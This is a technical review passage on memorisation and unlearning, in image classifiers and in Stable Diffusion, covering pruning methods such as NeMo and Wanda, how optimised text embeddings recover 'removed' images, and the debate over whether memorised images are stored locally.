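Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate removing the influence of particular examples, which they call untraining, from removing a whole concept. They use a standard measure of how far a model has memorised an example:

memorisation = P(given label, trained with the example) − P(given label, trained without it)

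In an invented example, a cat mislabelled as a chair might score 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while an ordinary cat might score 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04. A developer hardly needs to change anything to untrain the ordinary cat, because the network would have recognised it anyway. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026), a network retrained without 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images still classified 86.3% of them correctly, about the same as for new images.

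The mislabelled cat contradicts what the network learned from other cats, so the network needs something extra to remember it, and that extra part may be small and separable. Recognising a whole class probably depends on features that other classes also use. The probe's 91.8% accuracy on a class that the retrained network had never seen supports this. Such a class may not be stored in any small set of weights, however good the attribution score is.

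The methods also differ in how they search. SalUn computes one gradient for thousands of images and selects half the network, while the search by Maini and colleagues targets one image, accounts for the others and updates its scores after every removal. Comparing small gradient masks with random ones on mislabelled images would show whether the type of target or the type of search matters more.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) turned this line of work into an unlearning method. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient on the forget set, selects the channels with the highest scores, resets them to random values and retrains them on the retained images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues object that a channel with a high score may matter just as much for the retained images. One of their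 remedies is to subtract each weight's score on the retain set. A weight that scores 10 on the forget set and 9 on the retain set then ranks below a weight that scores 4 and 0, because their adjusted scores are 1 and 4.

They report that taking the retain set into account consistently reduced damage to the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones, across eleven settings. This improvement over the forget-only score doesn't show that either score beats a random mask. Habbati and colleagues tried a similar subtraction for one class and one seed, and it did not make the mask noticeably more specific to that class.

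## Memorised images that survive the pruning of selected weights

Image generators also memorise training images and sometimes reproduce one almost exactly. Two research groups scored the neurons or weights of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, and deleted the highest-scoring ones. The usual prompts then mostly stopped producing the memorised images. But in *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) got most of the images back from the pruned models by changing only the input.

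### From a prompt to a training image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained to predict the random noise that developers add to captioned images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, typically over about 50 steps. A separate network turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of 59,136 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.4. It enters the model through the cross-attention layers and guides every step.

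At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt, p₁, and one with an empty prompt, p₀. It combines them as

p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

where w is a setting such as 7 that strengthens the prompt's influence. Normally, different starting noise gives different pictures. With a memorised prompt, p₁ is so far from p₀ that the prompt overrides the noise, and the same training image appears almost every time. According to *TACO* (2026), this is more likely when the training data repeats an image or pairs it with a very specific caption. Some prompts bring back a near-exact, or verbatim, copy. Others reproduce only a template, such as the background or the general layout.

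### Choosing what to delete

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the value layers of cross-attention, which pass on the content of the embedding. Their method, NeMo, looks for neurons with unusual activations:

z = (activation on the memorised prompt − average activation on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation

NeMo switches off the neurons with a z-score above 5 or below −5. It lowers this threshold, and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer, until the model's first denoising step varies noticeably with the starting noise. It then switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. A neuron stays on the list for deletion if switching it back on brings back the memorised pattern.

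Like causal tracing, this method restores parts one at a time, so it can detect an image stored in two places. But it can do so only if the first stage flagged both places, and only for the prompt in use.

NeMo selected a median of four neurons for each verbatim copy. Switching them off lowered the similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09 on a copy-detection score, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough. The quality of other images hardly changed even with 750 neurons off. So NeMo's score does identify neurons that matter for the memorised prompt. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons memorise the images, but also that the neurons trigger a reproduction that other parts of the network carry out.

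In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) deleted individual weights in the feed-forward layers instead. They removed a weight if its Wanda score (weight size times typical input size) was in the top 1% of its row and was higher on memorised prompts than on an empty prompt. They computed the scores from ten prompts at a time and tested each pruned model on the other 490. Copying fell in all ten pruned models, and general image quality stayed about the same.

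They also fine-tuned a model on a dataset that repeated 100 images 50 times each. A search for memorised images found eight before pruning and none afterwards. However, they did not compare their selection with a random 1% of the weights. Comparing scores with those for an empty prompt is also a weak filter, because weights that matter for any text at all would pass it.

### Getting the images back

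Kowalczuk and colleagues, who include all five of NeMo's developers, tested both methods on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their main results cover the 112 prompts that produce verbatim copies. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 for similarity. Before pruning, the model reproduced 98% of the images.

They then skipped the typed prompt and adjusted the text embedding directly, in small steps, to make the pruned model produce the image. They kept the model's weights fixed. The last row of the table gives the results of the same test on images that the unpruned model had not memorised.

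| Share of images reproduced | Typed prompt | Embedding after 25 steps | After 50 steps | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Memorised, after Wanda pruning | 0% | 49% | 72% | 91% |
| Not memorised, unpruned model | 0% | 0% | 2% | 25% |

Random starting numbers worked about as well as the original prompt's embedding, with 99% for NeMo and 78% for Wanda after 50 steps.

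The procedure requires the target image and full access to the model, so it tests what the model still holds and isn't a practical way to steal unknown images. When Kowalczuk and colleagues instead used an existing method to search for typed prompts, they recovered none of the memorised images. Pruning may therefore be useful for a service that accepts only text, but it isn't enough for a developer who has to delete an image or plans to release the weights.

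### Why images that were not memorised matter

An optimised embedding can also make a model produce an image it never memorised. The embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture that the model generates has only 16,384, so the optimiser has a lot of freedom. With 1,000 optimisation steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues reproduced all 100 of the non-memorised photographs they tried. Without a control, the 99% and 72% could have come from the optimisation alone.

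They therefore stopped at 50 steps. In the unpruned model, memorised images needed about ten steps and non-memorised ones about 500. Even images the model had generated from ordinary captions took up to 200. When the researchers kept the embedding's overall size smaller than that of any natural prompt they found, the model still reproduced memorised images within 50 steps, while non-memorised ones needed 10,000.

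This is good evidence that the pruned models still held information about the images. But the difference is a matter of degree, and the control is imperfect because some of the memorised images are podcast covers, which may be easier to reproduce than photographs even if a model has not memorised them. A model retrained without the 112 images would be a better reference.

### Three tests of locality

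Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that the model doesn't store a memorised image in any small set of weights. They took one memorised image and optimised 100 embeddings from different random starting points. All 100 reproduced the image, yet each stayed close to its starting point, so they were scattered across the text space. Starting from 100 unrelated prompts gave the same result. Blocking one region of the text space therefore won't stop the model from reproducing the image. But these results concern inputs, and many different inputs could reproduce the image through the same weights.

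Kowalczuk and colleagues next compared the model's activations during the first denoising step, always with the same starting noise. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, activations for the 100 embeddings of one image differed about as much as activations for 100 prompts that each produce a different image. A score based on the activations from one prompt can therefore miss neurons that matter for another. This variation is partly due to how scattered the embeddings are, since NeMo's value layers multiply the embedding directly by a weight matrix, and very different embeddings will usually cause very different activations there. In layers that work on the picture itself, activations varied clearly more between different images than between embeddings of the same image, and this difference increased deeper in the network. They consider this unsurprising, but it means that the embeddings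 of one image could still share a location later in the model.

The remaining test ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each embedding and measured how much each method's selected weights overlapped across embeddings, using the same index as Habbati and colleagues. Wanda's index was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, partly because it selected no weights in three of the seven layers, which counts as perfect agreement.

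An index of 0.6 means that two equally large sets share 75% of their weights, whereas two random selections of 1% would have an index of about 0.005. The selections for one image can therefore overlap substantially and still have a low index. Stronger evidence against the scores is that selections for different images overlapped about as much, so neither score identified weights specific to one image. Chavhan and colleagues had also found large overlaps between groups of prompts, and concluded that memorised images share a small region of the model. The overlap could equally come from weights that the model uses for all text.

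### Distributed storage or several routes to one store

All three results could occur even if the model stored the image in one place. Suppose neurons a and b respond to the text, a later weight s = 1 holds the image, and the image appears whenever s × (a + b) reaches 1. The original prompt gives a = 1 and b = 0, so NeMo selects a and deletes it. A different embedding gives b = 1, and the image returns. The two embeddings, their activations and the selected neurons all differ, but deleting s alone would stop both embeddings from producing the image. NeMo would not find s because it searches only the layers where the text comes in.

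Other evidence makes a single store less likely. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers, and the memorised images still appeared. Results from stronger Wanda pruning also count against a single store. Deleting 5% of the weights in the targeted layers cut the share of images that optimised embeddings could reproduce to 8%, and deleting 10% cut it to 1%. But image quality fell sharply, with FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, rising from 14.4 in the unpruned model to 37.3 with 10% deleted. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not delete a random 10% for comparison, so the images may have disappeared because the model had become worse at producing any image.

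Scoring from a single prompt explains only part of the problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo for five rounds, each time using new embeddings that still triggered the images after the previous deletions. Typed prompts then reproduced none of the images, but optimised embeddings still reproduced 99%. In some cases, NeMo eventually found nothing more to delete even though the image still appeared. However, five rounds cover few of the possible embeddings, and every round searched the same value layers.

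Wanda's main result pooled scores from all 500 prompts and left 73% of images recoverable. Scoring each image from its own prompt worked better, leaving 46% recoverable. Some of the weights that matter therefore seem to be specific to an image, or at least to its prompt.

Other researchers still locate memorisation in a small part of the model. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by how much a prompt changes their attention pattern, then weakened three heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers. Weakening the highest-scoring heads reduced copying most, weakening random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the lowest-scoring heads had almost none. Like NeMo's random control, this shows that the score finds parts that matter for memorised prompts, but not whether the same heads matter for other embeddings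 that produce the same image.

### Training the whole model

Instead of pruning selected weights, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the denoising network. They first made replacement images that resembled each memorised image without copying it. In each pass through the images, they searched for embeddings that still reproduced the originals and trained the model to produce the replacements from those embeddings. They also trained it on ordinary captioned images, which preserved general quality.

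After five passes, optimised embeddings reproduced only 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. A model trained to predict human preferences ranked the results a little below those from NeMo. After another round of training on ordinary images, they ranked above NeMo's, and the share of memorised images that came back stayed at 3%. That round is also a mild relearning test, although it included none of the removed images.

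The procedure takes about 20 seconds per image plus 10 seconds per image for each pass, or a little over two hours for 112 images on one A100 graphics card. NeMo takes about 15 seconds per image, or half an hour in total.

The 2% figure understates how many images can be recovered, because the test used the same 50-step search as the training. With 100 steps from random starting points, 29% of the images came back. A 100-step search starting from captions reproduced 8% of non-memorised images in the original model. Using 100-step searches during training lowered the 29% to 5%.

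Kowalczuk and colleagues take the success of this method as further evidence against locality, but it differs from pruning in the number of weights it changes, its use of many embeddings per image, and its giving the model a replacement output. SISS, an earlier method that trains the whole denoising network without searching for such embeddings, left 39% of the images recoverable. The new method also failed when the researchers trained only small added matrices (LoRA), but they attached these throughout the network, so this restricted the kind of change more than its location. A direct test would run the same fine-tuning on weights selected from many embeddings, on an equal number of random weights, and on all weights.

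### Dependence on an old model

Nearly all this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022, which may trigger memorised images in an unusual way. It pads short prompts with copies of the end-of-text marker, whose embedding summarises the whole prompt. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) found that the output's similarity to the original output was still 0.42 when they blanked out the embeddings of the prompt's words, but only 0.04 when they blanked out those of the marker and its copies instead. Version 2.1 doesn't repeat the marker, and exact copying is much rarer there.

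Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated their main tests on version 2.0, but found only 32 clearly memorised images. Optimised embeddings reproduced all of them after NeMo, 53% after Wanda pruning and 6% after whole-model training. Kowalczuk and colleagues say that version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, although *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) also uses prompt sets for version 2.1 and another model, Realistic Vision. Kim and No note that researchers have not yet systematically examined memorisation in newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.
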